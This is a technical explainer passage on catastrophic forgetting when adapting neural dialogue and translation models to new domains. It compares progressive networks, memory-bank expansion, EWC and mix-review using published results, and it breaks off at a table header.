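Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, designed their method for agents that learn one video game after another. They train an ordinary network, which they call a column, on the first task. Then they freeze all its weights and place a second column beside it, with random weights of its own. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and also from the same level of every older column:

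hₗ⁽ⁿ⁾ = f( Wₗ⁽ⁿ⁾ hₗ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ Uₗ⁽ⁿᵐ⁾ hₗ₋₁⁽ᵐ⁾ )

Here hₗ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the output of layer l in column n, and W holds the column's own weights. U holds the sideways weights that bring in the output of an earlier column m, and the sum runs over all columns before n. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit in a film column outputs 2 and has a sideways weight of 0.3, while a unit in the Ubuntu column outputs 1 and has a weight of 0.5. A unit in the next Ubuntu layer then outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. If the film unit doesn't help with support questions, training can reduce the 0.3 to zero.

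The film column receives no input from the Ubuntu column, and its weights stay fixed during Ubuntu training. It therefore gives the same output for a film line as it did before that training, so its forgetting score is zero by construction.

The sideways connections are useful only if they improve on training a separate network for each task. Rusu and colleagues measured this by comparing each agent's average score during training with that of a single column trained on the target game alone. On a set of Atari games, two columns averaged 132% of that baseline, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 133%, and four columns averaged 141%. When the first column had random weights instead of trained ones, the figure was 96%, so the gain came from what the first column had learned. Fine-tuning helped on five of twelve target games, and progressive networks helped on eight.

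The price is size. With equal columns, the number of units grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but every new column needs sideways weights from all the earlier ones. If one column has S weights between two layers, K columns have S × K(K+1)/2. Two domains need three times the weights of one, five domains need 15 times, and 37 domains would need 703 times. Rusu and colleagues also passed the sideways signals through a small extra layer to reduce their dimension, but the matrix that does the reducing still takes input from every older column and so grows too. (They called these layers adapters, a name that later came to mean a small trainable block inside a frozen model.)

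Much of the added capacity goes unused. Rusu and colleagues estimated how strongly an agent's actions depended on each feature by computing Fisher information, as EWC does, but for the units' outputs instead of the weights. As they added columns, the agent depended on a smaller share of the old features and less on the features in the newest column. They suggested making later columns smaller or pruning them.

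Dialogue poses the harder problem of choosing an output layer. Each column has its own, and Rusu and colleagues note that picking the right one requires knowing the task. A game-playing agent usually knows which game it is in, but a chatbot gets only the message, and Asghar and colleagues list this need for a domain label as the method's main drawback. They therefore used the newest output layer for every message. That layer trains only on Ubuntu conversations, so a film line passes through the intact film column and then through an output layer never trained on film replies. The guarantee against forgetting no longer applies, and Asghar and colleagues tested progressive networks in a situation that Rusu and colleagues had left for future work.

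A system could first guess which domain an input belongs to. Sodhani, Chandar and Bengio (2018), in *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning*, cite an image-recognition method that trains a small extra network for each task to select the right expert. Film lines and Ubuntu questions are different enough that a simple classifier might do well, but Asghar and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

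### Wider hidden states

The second way to grow a recurrent network is to add units to its hidden state and train everything. Leaving out the gates, one step of the grown network looks like this, where h holds the old units and g the new ones:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B gₜ₋₁ + input from the current word

gₜ = C hₜ₋₁ + E gₜ₋₁ + input from the current word

A progressive network freezes A, leaves out B, and trains C and E. Hidden-state expansion trains all four matrices. The new units feed back into the old ones, and a single output layer uses both, so the system needs no domain label. Training can also change anything the network learned from films.

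This freedom causes trouble even before training begins. B and the weights leading into g start out random, so the old units receive random input through B. This slightly changes the network's responses to film lines, and the disturbance carries over from each word to the next because hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁.

### The progressive memory bank

Asghar and colleagues leave the size of the hidden state alone and put the extra weights outside it. Their memory bank is a list of slots, each with two trainable vectors, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. At every word, the network compares its previous hidden state with each key:

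aⱼ = exp(hₜ₋₁ᵀ kⱼ)

The exponential makes every aⱼ positive, and a larger one means a better match. Dividing by the total gives each slot its share of the attention, and the shares determine a weighted average of the values:

αⱼ = aⱼ / (a₁ + … + a_N)

cₜ = α₁v₁ + … + α_N v_N

The network joins the memory content cₜ to the vector for the current word and uses both to compute the next hidden state. Because each slot has two vectors, the model can learn when to use a slot separately from what the slot contributes. The bank contains weights that training adjusts like any others. It doesn't store training examples, so it isn't a form of replay, and no slot stands for a particular sentence or fact.

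When the Ubuntu data arrives, the procedure is as follows:

1. Load the film model with all its weights and its N slots.
2. Add M new slots with random keys and values.
3. Compute the attention shares over all N + M slots.
4. Train every weight on the Ubuntu data, including the old slots and the recurrent network.

The researchers tested the memory bank both with and without an enlarged vocabulary, in which the new support words start from random vectors.

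The encoder and the decoder have separate banks. Each domain added 1,024 new slots, and each key and value has 1,024 numbers to match the hidden state, so 1,024 slots hold about 2.1 million weights. Every further domain adds the same number of weights, whereas progressive networks grow quadratically because of their sideways connections. In tests with a smaller network on sentence classification, a single new slot did no better than plain fine-tuning, and the benefit levelled off at around 500 slots. According to Asghar, 500 slots add about 10% more capacity per domain.

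Asghar and colleagues found that a recurrent network with a memory bank performed about as well as one without when both were trained on a single domain. The bank mainly provides a place to add weights later.

### Freezing the old weights or training them

In preliminary tests, Asghar and colleagues found that freezing the recurrent network and the old slots, as in a progressive network, and training only the new slots did worse than training everything. They concluded that new slots add little capacity when nothing else can change, but they published no figures for these tests.

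The model's design makes this result plausible. New slots affect the hidden state only through cₜ, which a frozen network processes with weights learned from film dialogue. The slots can change cₜ but not how the network uses it. In a progressive network, by contrast, the new column has its own layers and output.

Freezing the old weights wouldn't have fully protected film dialogue either. The attention shares must add up to one, so a new slot takes some attention from the old ones. A film line therefore produces a different cₜ once the bank has grown, even if the old weights haven't changed. Only a separate output path, like the one in a progressive column, prevents this.

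Training the old weights can make the network forget the old domain, as plain fine-tuning can. The researchers' intuition is that a network with more capacity can learn the new domain while overwriting less of the old one. They tested this by fine-tuning the same model with and without new slots, and the version without them forgot more.

### A theorem comparing memory with wider states

Hidden-state expansion could in principle offer the same benefit, since it also adds capacity and trains all the parameters. Asghar and colleagues give a theorem that favours memory expansion, comparing how much each method changes the old hidden units in a single step, before any training on the new domain.

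The theorem assumes a recurrent network without gates or other nonlinearities, and a previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ that is the same before and after growth. The old state has D units. Each memory value has d numbers, and hidden-state expansion also adds d units. The new units, the memory values (old and new) and the weights connecting them to the old units are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². The theorem also assumes that the new slots together receive no more attention than the old slots together.

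The proof starts with the wider hidden state. Each old unit changes by a sum of d products, each of a random weight in B and a random new unit. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the numbers are independent with mean zero. Each of the d remaining terms contributes σ² × σ². Over all D old units, the expected squared change is:

Wider hidden state: D d σ⁴

With a larger memory bank, the old units change only because the memory content changes. Write Δc for that change. The same calculation gives:

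Larger memory bank: D d σ² × Var(Δc)

The theorem holds if Var(Δc), the variance of one number in Δc, is at most σ². The change in memory content is a weighted sum of the slots' values, Δc = Σ βⱼvⱼ, where βⱼ is the change in slot j's share of the attention. For a new slot, βⱼ is its whole new share, because it had no share before. The values are random and independent, so Var(Δc) = σ² Σ βⱼ², and we need to show that Σ βⱼ² ≤ 1. The new slots together receive no more attention than the old ones, so no old slot loses more than the share it keeps. Every βⱼ is therefore no larger in size than slot j's new share. The new shares add up to one, so their squares add up to at most one, and therefore Σ βⱼ² ≤ 1.

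Take a bank with two old slots and one new slot, where the unnormalised attention aⱼ is 2 and 1 for the old slots and 1 for the new one:

| Slot | Unnormalised attention | Share before | Share after | Change βⱼ | βⱼ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old slot 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 0.028 |
| Old slot 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 0.007 |
| New slot | 1 | none | 1/4 | +1/4 | 0.063 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.097 |

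The expected disturbance from the larger memory is 0.097 × D d σ⁴, about a tenth of that from the wider hidden state. If D and d are both 1,024 and σ² is 1/1,024, the squared length of the old hidden state is 1 on average. The wider state disturbs it by 1, as large as the state itself, and the new memory slot disturbs it by about 0.1.

The difference has two causes. The new slot gets only a quarter of the attention, so it can replace only a quarter of the old memory content. The content is also an average over slots, and averaging independent random vectors partly cancels them. If 1,024 old and 1,024 new slots all received equal attention, the squared attention weights would add up to only 0.0005. Under the theorem's condition, the total can never exceed one half, so the published bound of one is looser than necessary.

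### Where the theorem stops

The assumption about the old slots is the weakest. New slots do start out random, but film training has shaped the old ones, and Asghar concedes in the thesis that the assumption "may not be true after the network is trained". If the values in the old slots had ten times the variance of those in the new one, the 0.10 in the example would rise to 0.41. The condition on attention may also fail in the dialogue experiment. Adding 1,024 slots for Ubuntu doubled the bank, so the condition would break if new slots attracted slightly more attention on average than old ones. The researchers expect the learned keys to match better than random ones, which is reasonable for film lines.

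The two kinds of growth also differ in size. The proof depends only on d, not on the number of weights, although Asghar describes both the theorem and the experiments as comparing models with equal numbers of weights. In the dialogue model, adding 1,024 hidden units to a gated network would take at least 9.4 million new weights, while adding 1,024 memory slots would take 2.1 million. With the same number of new weights as the memory bank, the wider network could have gained at most about 300 units, which would cut its expected disturbance to 0.29 of the theorem's figure. A memory bank still has the advantage at 0.10, but not near the limit of one half.

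The theorem also covers only one step. A reply may take twenty, and the altered state at each step changes the next attention shares and hidden state. The proof uses a linear network without gates, and gates can dampen or preserve a disturbance. Asghar and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is restricted and that the theorem doesn't bound the adapted model's performance. They argue that stability matters most at the start of adaptation, when the new weights are essentially noise.

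The theorem's main limitation is that it covers the model only before the first gradient step on target data, and those steps cause most of the forgetting. Plain fine-tuning adds no weights, so its disturbance by this measure is zero, lower than for either kind of growth. The two-weight model in the first section also began with zero disturbance, but its source loss still rose from 0 to 5.05. Only the experiments can show whether memory slots reduce this forgetting in dialogue.

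### Growing a network without disturbing it

The initial disturbance comes from the random starting values and can be avoided with Net2Net, a method that copies existing units and splits their outgoing weights between the copies. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0.8 has the same effect as two identical copies with weights of 0.4 each. Sodhani and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks and found that exact copies made the matrix of recurrent weights nearly impossible to train. Adding noise fixes this but normally changes the output, so they chose noise that cancels out. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 make the copies differ but still add up to 0.8.

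By the theorem's measure, a hidden state widened in this way would be better than a memory bank with random new slots, but it wouldn't necessarily forget less. Sodhani and colleagues trained recurrent networks on increasingly long sequences, in tasks such as copying a string of random bits. A network with 256 units from the start learned the new lengths well but did badly on the earlier ones. Networks remembered the earlier lengths much better when the researchers blocked any weight update that would raise the loss on ten stored examples from each. The best combination used the stored examples throughout to protect what the network had learned, and grew from 128 units to 256 when it got stuck, which gave it room for new tasks.

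Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, found that a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, can also forget its old domain while keeping its added capacity. Lok trained a model with 253 million weights on Wikipedia text, then added 36 new blocks after the existing ones, bringing the total to 857 million. The new blocks initially left the output unchanged. Lok froze the old weights and trained only the new blocks on books and then on computer code. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 481, although all 36 independent ways of changing the output that the new blocks had added were still there. The model forgot because every input passes through the new blocks, including inputs from the old domain.

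Freezing in the memory bank has the same problem. Frozen weights protect an old domain only if its inputs can bypass the new weights, which again requires a domain label or a way to guess the domain.

Other recent results are more encouraging for adding capacity without labels. *SCALE* (2025), from Samsung SDS, widens the layers of a language model and freezes all the pretrained weights. On a benchmark of invented biographies, the widened model forgot much less than a model with extra layers, and after training on Korean text it retained more of its English ability.

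Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, used the same copy-and-halve trick as Net2Net inside Gemma3-1B, a small language model from Google. They trained only the copies on tasks such as translation and science questions. The model learned these about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, stayed within two percentage points of its original level. Ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks least like the model's earlier training brought that accuracy close to zero. These results don't directly conflict with Lok's, because a single test of common sense is a narrower check than perplexity, which covers every word of the old text.

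Adila and colleagues also tried training some of the original weights along with the copies. This version did better on mathematical reasoning, but its accuracy on the common-sense test fell gradually as they enlarged more layers. Asghar and colleagues had faced the same choice with their recurrent network and trained all of it.

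## From film dialogue to Ubuntu support: what the comparison found

Asghar and colleagues trained their chatbot on 200,000 of the film pairs and held back another 20,000, half for tuning and half for testing. They also split the 6,000 Ubuntu pairs not used for training evenly between tuning and testing. Then they compared the memory bank with the other approaches.

All the models below have a memory bank, but it grows only in the rows marked "larger memory". Plain fine-tuning lowers the score on film dialogue, and the last column shows how much of that loss each method recovers.

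| Model | Film BLEU-2 | Ubuntu BLEU-2 | Film word-vector similarity | Ubuntu word-vector similarity | Film loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 3.07 | 0.71 | 0.498 | 0.471 | |
| Ubuntu only | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.462 | 0.487 | |
| Joint training | 2.65 | 0.89 | 0.471 | 0.462 | 77% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0% |
| Wider hidden state | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.503 | 0.495 | −9% |
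| Wider hidden state, new vocabulary | 1.26 | 1.42 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 3% |
| Progressive network | 1.30 | 1.41 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 5% |
| EWC | 1.40 | 1.38 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 10% |
| Larger memory | 1.44 | 1.21 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 12% |
| Larger memory, new vocabulary | 1.64 | 1.65 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 23% |

Plain fine-tuning cut the film score from 3.07 to 1.21, a loss of 1.86 points. EWC recovered 0.19 points, or 10% of that loss. Even the best method, a larger memory with new vocabulary, recovered less than a quarter of it.

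All the scores are very low. A model whose replies matched 9% of the reference words and 1% of the word pairs would score 3, about what the film model scores on film dialogue. Part of that score doesn't depend on film training. A model trained only on Ubuntu scores 0.92 on film lines, probably because both domains use many of the same common words. Measured from 0.92 instead of zero, plain fine-tuning kept about 13% of the gain from film training, and the best method kept a third.

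Joint training kept most of the film score but did worse on Ubuntu than a model trained on Ubuntu alone. The film data may have dominated training, since there were 22 film pairs for every Ubuntu pair and the researchers don't mention giving the Ubuntu pairs extra weight. Joint training is therefore a poor guide to what was achievable on Ubuntu in this experiment.

The model with the wider hidden state learned Ubuntu dialogue well but forgot more film dialogue than the model with plain fine-tuning. This fits the theorem that new hidden units disturb the old network more than new memory slots do, although the theorem applies only before training starts.

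EWC also scored higher than plain fine-tuning on Ubuntu, 1.38 against 1.10, although its penalty limits how much the weights can adapt to the new domain. Plain fine-tuning probably overfits because 9,000 pairs are few for a network of this size, so any constraint on the weights helps. If so, the scores partly reflect how well each method works with little data, which is a different problem from forgetting.

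### Two measures that disagree

Word-vector similarity showed no forgetting of film dialogue. Plain fine-tuning on Ubuntu raised the film score from 0.498 to 0.509, and every other method that trained on film first and Ubuntu second also ended above 0.498. Joint training kept the most film skill by BLEU-2 but had the lowest word-vector similarity of the models trained on both domains.

The 9,000 support messages probably didn't make the chatbot better at film conversation. More likely, the word-vector measure barely captures that skill. A model that had never trained on a film line scored 0.462, only 0.036 below one trained on 200,000 of them, while their BLEU-2 scores were 0.92 and 3.07. Averaging the word vectors of a reply blurs the differences between replies, so a bland sentence made of common words can be close to almost any reference. The BLEU-2 scores are therefore the only evidence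 of forgetting in this experiment.

Asghar and colleagues compared their best version, the larger memory with new vocabulary, with each of the other models. They used a one-tailed Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of paired scores is reliably higher than another. Their best version was significantly better than every other adaptation method on both BLEU-2 scores. They didn't test the other methods against each other, so the order of EWC, the progressive network and the larger memory without new vocabulary is uncertain. EWC and that memory model differ by 0.04 points on film. The researchers also give only one score per method, so we can't tell how much the scores would change with a second training run.

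They also printed some of the best model's replies. To "i'm steve. what's your name?" it answered "my name is opera", and to "my terminal is stuck" it answered "what version is it?". Other replies made less sense, such as "so your issue is a great work cd" to a user who was rebooting. The model could usually pick a suitable style from the message alone, answering film lines casually and Ubuntu questions technically. But they didn't print the fine-tuned model's replies to the same prompts, so we can't see what the larger memory improved.

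### Who got the new words

The best model added both memory slots and words from the Ubuntu support domain. With the larger memory but without the new words, the model's BLEU-2 score was slightly higher than EWC's on the old domain, film (1.44 against 1.40), but clearly lower on the new one, Ubuntu (1.21 against 1.38).

EWC and the progressive network almost certainly used the old vocabulary, though the paper doesn't state this outright. Its table marks vocabulary expansion only on the memory and hidden-state rows. A slide from a seminar on the work by Asghar and colleagues lists the competing methods and puts an asterisk, meaning "with and without additional vocabulary", beside fine-tuning and the two kinds of expansion, but not beside EWC or the progressive network.

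EWC allows new words to be added to the vocabulary. A new word's vector has no old value to stay close to, so training could adjust it freely while the penalty protected the rest of the network. EWC with new vocabulary would have been the natural comparison for the best memory model, but the dialogue table doesn't include it. The table also has no row for plain fine-tuning with new vocabulary, which would show how much of the 1.64 came from the new words and how much from the memory slots.

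It isn't safe to guess those missing scores, because the new words raised the larger memory's Ubuntu score from 1.21 to 1.65 but lowered the wider hidden state's from 1.61 to 1.42. There's no obvious reason for support words to hurt a model on support questions. If the drop is noise, EWC's 0.17-point lead over the larger memory on Ubuntu could be noise too.

### The progressive network without a domain label

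The progressive network scored only 1.30 on film dialogue, although its film column stayed frozen. Asghar and colleagues think this was probably because every reply came from the Ubuntu output layer.

With a domain label, the network could have answered film lines through the film column and that column's output layer. Its film score would then be about 3.07, the same as before adaptation, and its Ubuntu score would stay at 1.41. No other method in the table comes close to both scores.

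A classifier that guessed the domain could replace the label, and it wouldn't need to be very accurate. If it sent 90% of messages to the right column, and scores averaged simply over messages (only roughly true of BLEU-2), the film score would be 0.9 × 3.07 + 0.1 × 1.30, or about 2.9. On Ubuntu, the misrouted tenth would get the film model's score of 0.71, which would make the overall score about 1.34. Sending one film line in five to the film column would be enough to match the larger memory's 1.64 on film.

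The same classifier could also choose between two separate models, one for film and one for Ubuntu, which score 3.07 and 1.29 on their own domains. Compared with the separate Ubuntu model, the progressive network's sideways connections gained 0.12 points. That gain is small for a network that grows quadratically with the number of domains, and noise could explain it.

### Five genres of sentence pairs

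The researchers treated dialogue as a supplementary experiment. Their main test was the sentence-pair task, with 390,000 training pairs across the five genres. The task has correct answers, so its scores are less noisy than dialogue scores. The recurrent network had 300 units, and each new genre added 500 memory slots.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns come from models trained on fiction and then on government documents. The last column is the average over all five genres at the end of the full sequence, calculated from the published scores.

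| Model | Fiction | Government | Average of five genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction only | 65.41 | 60.87 | |
| Government only | 56.77 | 67.01 | |
| Joint training | 66.02 | 70.00 | 68.78 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.62 | 69.90 | 67.30 (with new vocabulary) |
| Wider hidden state | 64.09 | 68.35 | |
| Progressive network | 64.47 | 68.25 | 65.82 |
| EWC | 66.02 | 64.10 | 65.50 |
| Larger memory | 66.23 | 70.21 | |
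| Larger memory, new vocabulary | 67.55 | 70.82 | 68.78 |

Plain fine-tuning on government text slightly improved the score on fiction, from 65.41 to 65.62. Asghar and colleagues think this is because the genres are highly correlated, so more data from one helps with the other. They still speak of catastrophic forgetting because plain fine-tuning ended with a lower fiction score than joint training or the larger memory. If forgetting means losing what a model could do before, plain fine-tuning caused none here. The test mostly measures how well each method uses extra data from a related genre.

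With new vocabulary, the larger memory matches joint training on average over the five genres. It also beats plain fine-tuning with the same vocabulary by 1.5 points, so the gain over fine-tuning must come from the memory slots.

EWC held the fiction score at 66.02 but reached only 64.10 on government text, below a model trained on government text from scratch. It raised the government score by 3.2 points over the fiction-only model, while plain fine-tuning raised it by 9.0. A penalty that is too strong would produce this pattern, because the weights can't move far enough to learn the new genre. In the dialogue experiment, the penalty looks too weak, if anything, because EWC scored better on the new domain than plain fine-tuning and recovered little of the old one. The paper doesn't give the penalty strength for either experiment, and the researchers note only that they based their version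 on a public implementation of EWC.

### A mixed record for EWC

Asghar and colleagues looked for an explanation in other papers and found that some teams had reported that EWC worked well, and others that it performed poorly. In their workshop paper, Asghar and colleagues cite one team whose EWC results were close to random guessing as support for their own low scores.

The closest comparison is in machine translation, where the models are also recurrent networks that turn one sequence into another. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019) trained models on news and film subtitles, then adapted them to patent abstracts. The models translated German, Russian and Chinese to and from English. The general training sets had between 323 and 730 million English words, and the patent sets between 0.8 and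 3.2 million.

The researchers estimated each weight's importance from squared gradients for the reference translations, a shortcut known as the empirical Fisher information. Computing these on 500,000 sentences took less than an hour on one graphics card, and using the full data set made no meaningful difference. They then scaled the importances to average 1, which makes a given penalty strength roughly comparable across models.

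For each direction they tried three learning rates (0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001) in combination with four penalty strengths. They tuned a rival method, multi-objective fine-tuning, in the same way. It has no weight penalty and instead trains the model to keep its outputs on the patent sentences close to those of the original general model. The table gives the BLEU scores on general text. For the weight penalty and multi-objective fine-tuning, it shows the best score among the settings that translated patents at least as well as plain fine-tuning did.

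| Direction | Before adaptation | Plain fine-tuning | Multi-objective fine-tuning | EWC | Loss recovered by EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 57% |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 | 85% |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 57% |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 61% |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 | 54% |
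| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 56% |

In the translation experiments, EWC recovered more than half of the loss in every direction without reducing quality on patents. In the film and Ubuntu experiment, it recovered 10%. Multi-objective fine-tuning did nearly as well as EWC from Russian to English, but with Chinese it recovered nothing unless patent quality fell.

### Why EWC did better in translation

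The most obvious difference is tuning. Thompson and colleagues tried twelve combinations of learning rate and penalty strength and found that both settings had a large effect on the result. Asghar and colleagues report one learning rate for dialogue, 0.0003. Thompson and colleagues trained their general models at that rate but adapted them at rates 3 to 300 times smaller. Larger steps move the weights further from their old values before the penalty can pull them back, so a high learning rate could have weakened EWC in the dialogue experiment at any penalty strength.

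Choosing the settings also takes held-out text from the old domain, because a developer has to test a model to see how much it has forgotten. Thompson and colleagues had development sets for both general text and patents. Asghar and colleagues had 10,000 film pairs for tuning, so they could have done the same. They used validation scores to choose the number of memory slots in both experiments, but they don't say whether they tuned EWC. If they didn't, the comparison favours the memory method.

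The translation models had no vocabulary problem either. They split words into about 30,000 common pieces, so they could still produce a rare word that never appeared in the general text by combining pieces. Thompson and colleagues worked out the pieces from the general data only and left them unchanged for patents. The dialogue model chose from a list of whole words, so with EWC it probably had to learn Ubuntu support without the words that support staff use.

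Similarity between the domains might also matter, but it can't account for the difference alone. Most sentences have much the same correct translation whether they come from a newspaper or a patent, so learning patents needn't conflict with what the model knows about news. In conversation, the best reply to "it's not working" depends on whether the speaker is talking about a marriage or a printer. But the translation domains were no easier by the size of the loss, since plain fine-tuning cut the general BLEU score by 64% to 85%, compared with 61% for the film BLEU-2 score. And the five genres of sentence pairs were so similar that plain fine-tuning did no harm, yet EWC did badly there. Five years later, Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, still described the causes of forgetting and its relationship to the adaptation data as under-explored.

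The scores are also less informative for dialogue than for translation. A translation has to convey a particular meaning, so a good one shares many words with the reference, and the translation scores before adaptation were between 23 and 44. A good film reply may share no words with the reference. At a score of 3.07, there is little signal to lose or recover, so even if a remedy preserved half of the model's conversational skill, the score might not show it.

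Of these explanations, tuning and vocabulary have the best support, since both correspond to known differences in how the researchers ran the experiments. Neither has been tested directly, which would require rerunning the film and Ubuntu experiment with new words added for every method and a search over EWC's settings.

### A stricter test of the penalty

Later work in translation was less favourable to EWC than Thompson and colleagues had been. Hasler, Domhan and colleagues wrote *Improving the Quality Trade-Off for Neural Machine Translation Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2021) at Amazon, which has hundreds of language pairs and wants to add new domains without retraining each system. They adapted strong transformer models, each to three new domains at once, with about 10,000 sentences per domain. The German-to-English domains were TED talks, translations of the Quran and customer-service chats.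 The English-to-French domains were medical text, legal text and software text that came partly from Ubuntu.

The comparison covered penalty strengths from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The penalty reduced forgetting, but most of the settings that protected the news score kept the models from learning much about the new domains. As the penalty weakened, the results moved towards those of plain fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate tenfold caused more forgetting, and lowering it tenfold brought smaller gains on the new domains, so neither change removed the trade-off.

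Hasler and colleagues mixed the new sentences with an equal number chosen at random from the original training set. This kept much more of the news quality than EWC did, at a similar quality on the new domains. Combining the mixed data with EWC gave the best trade-off. From German to English, the combination scored 44.0 on news and EWC alone scored 42.0, while their scores on the new domains were almost the same (40.0 and 40.2). From English to French, the combination scored 39.5 on news and EWC alone scored 38.7.

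The combination also has a basis in the mathematics of EWC. The derivation assumes that, once the weights are known, the old data carry no further information about the new data. That is doubtful for two domains of the same language. Hasler and colleagues replace this with a milder assumption, that a small random sample A₁ of the old data carries whatever further information there is. The loss then becomes

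L(θ) = L_new(θ) + L_A₁(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

which is EWC with the sample's own loss added. In practice it means training on the new data and the sample together under the usual penalty.

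## From news text to small talk: what a pretrained dialogue model loses

In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019, revised 2021) mixed old training data into a chatbot's new data, two years before Hasler and colleagues used a similar method for translation. The source domain was news and the target domain was casual conversation. The chatbot didn't need to keep writing news, so they asked which useful abilities it lost along with that one.

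The model was a transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. The researchers pretrained it on 2.7 billion words of news, in 20 passes. In their main version, next-sentence pretraining, the model learned to write the next sentence of an article from the preceding ones, a task close to replying in conversation. They then fine-tuned it on one of three small dialogue sets: DailyDialog (everyday conversations, 1.3 million words), Switchboard (telephone calls, 1.2 million) or the Cornell film scripts (4.5 million). Like the translation models, the dialogue model built words from pieces, so new vocabulary wasn't an obstacle.

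### Why losing the news matters

During fine-tuning, the model's loss on held-out news rose steeply. This does not in itself make a chatbot worse, so He and colleagues avoid calling it catastrophic.

Pretraining on news taught the model about the films and politicians that people discuss. DailyDialog is about 2,000 times smaller than the news text, so the model can learn from it how people make small talk, but hardly anything about these subjects. Pretraining also taught the model to write sentences that follow from the ones before. Dialogue models trained from scratch are poor at this and often give the same bland reply whatever the user says. Fine-tuning on DailyDialog could erase both this knowledge and this skill with little effect on the dialogue test scores, because the test conversations come from the same narrow set as the training ones.

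### Mix-review and the equal penalty

The researchers' own remedy, mix-review, adds a fresh random sample of the news text to every pass through the dialogue data (an epoch):

L(θ) = L_dialogue(θ) + r · L_news(θ)

Here r is the number of news utterances for each dialogue utterance. It starts at a chosen value, the mix-ratio, and is multiplied by a constant, the mix-decay, after each epoch. In the paper's example, the dialogue set has 100,000 utterances, the mix-ratio is 4 and the mix-decay is 0.9, so the first epoch includes 400,000 news utterances and the second 360,000. The published loss curve is for a faster decay of 0.7.

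| Epoch | News utterances, decay 0.9 | News utterances, decay 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 360,000 | 280,000 |
| 5 | 262,000 | 96,000 |
| 10 | 155,000 | 16,000 |
| 15 | 92,000 | 2,700 |

With the faster decay, the number of news utterances falls below the 100,000 dialogue utterances in the fifth epoch. Ten epochs would use about 1.3 million news utterances and a million dialogue utterances, so training would take a little over twice as long as plain fine-tuning, but still far less time than pretraining.

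The rival remedy is the equal penalty from the two-weight example, applied here to the distance from the pretrained weights θ*:

L(θ) = L_dialogue(θ) + λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

He and colleagues tried 30 combinations of ratio and decay, and five values of the penalty weight λ from 0.00001 to 0.1. They kept the settings that gave the lowest perplexity on held-out dialogue, so neither remedy was tuned to preserve knowledge. A λ above 0.1 might have preserved more.

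On the dialogue test sets, the remedies made little difference to perplexity:

| Model | DailyDialog | Switchboard | Film scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 24.83 | 51.14 | 49.48 |
| Pretrained, plain fine-tuning | 11.54 | 26.37 | 28.06 |
| Pretrained, equal penalty | 11.19 | 26.25 | 27.80 |
| Pretrained, mix-review | 11.07 | 25.92 | 27.54 |

Pretraining roughly halves perplexity, and mix-review lowers it by another 2% to 4%. Both remedies also reduced overfitting, which could explain gains of this size even without retained knowledge. Judging by this table alone, forgetting the news text would seem harmless.

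### What the models still knew about 2016

The researchers tested the models' knowledge directly with 365 terms that trended on Google in 2016, such as "iPhone 7" and "Deadpool", each with a short description. They prompted the models with lines such as "please tell me about Deadpool" or, in a news style, "here's some news about Deadpool", and scored the replies against the descriptions with BLEU-2. They don't say whether their scale runs to 1 or to 100, so the scores below are comparable only with each other.

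| Model | DailyDialog | Switchboard | Film scripts | Film scripts, news-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, before fine-tuning | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Equal penalty | 0.226 | 0.203 | 0.285 | 0.202 |
| Mix-review | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.396 | 0.212 |

With conversational prompts, the pretrained model scores 0.245, and plain fine-tuning on DailyDialog lowers this to 0.162, a loss of about a third. On the same kind of prompt, the penalty raises the fine-tuned model's score to 0.226 and mix-review raises it to 0.261. The headline comparison by He and colleagues shows a loss of more than half because it uses the pretrained model's score on news-style prompts, 0.347.

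In the last column, which covers news-style prompts, the film-script model scores 0.212 after mix-review and 0.207 after plain fine-tuning, both far below 0.347. Mix-review therefore seems to have helped the model use its knowledge in conversation without preserving how it responded to news-style prompts. The reason isn't clear, but a line such as "let me tell you about Deadpool" may look like film dialogue to a model trained on film scripts.

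The sample replies show the kind of detail that plain fine-tuning loses. Asked about Pokémon Go, the model with plain fine-tuning called it "a new game that can be played with kids", while the mix-review model called it a popular mobile game in which "you're expected to catch pokemon". These replies were hand-picked as the most relevant of 30 from each model.

Crowd workers also held about 600 eight-turn conversations with each DailyDialog model and rated them. Each conversation was about a random trending term.

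| Model | Knowledge | Consistency | Engagement |
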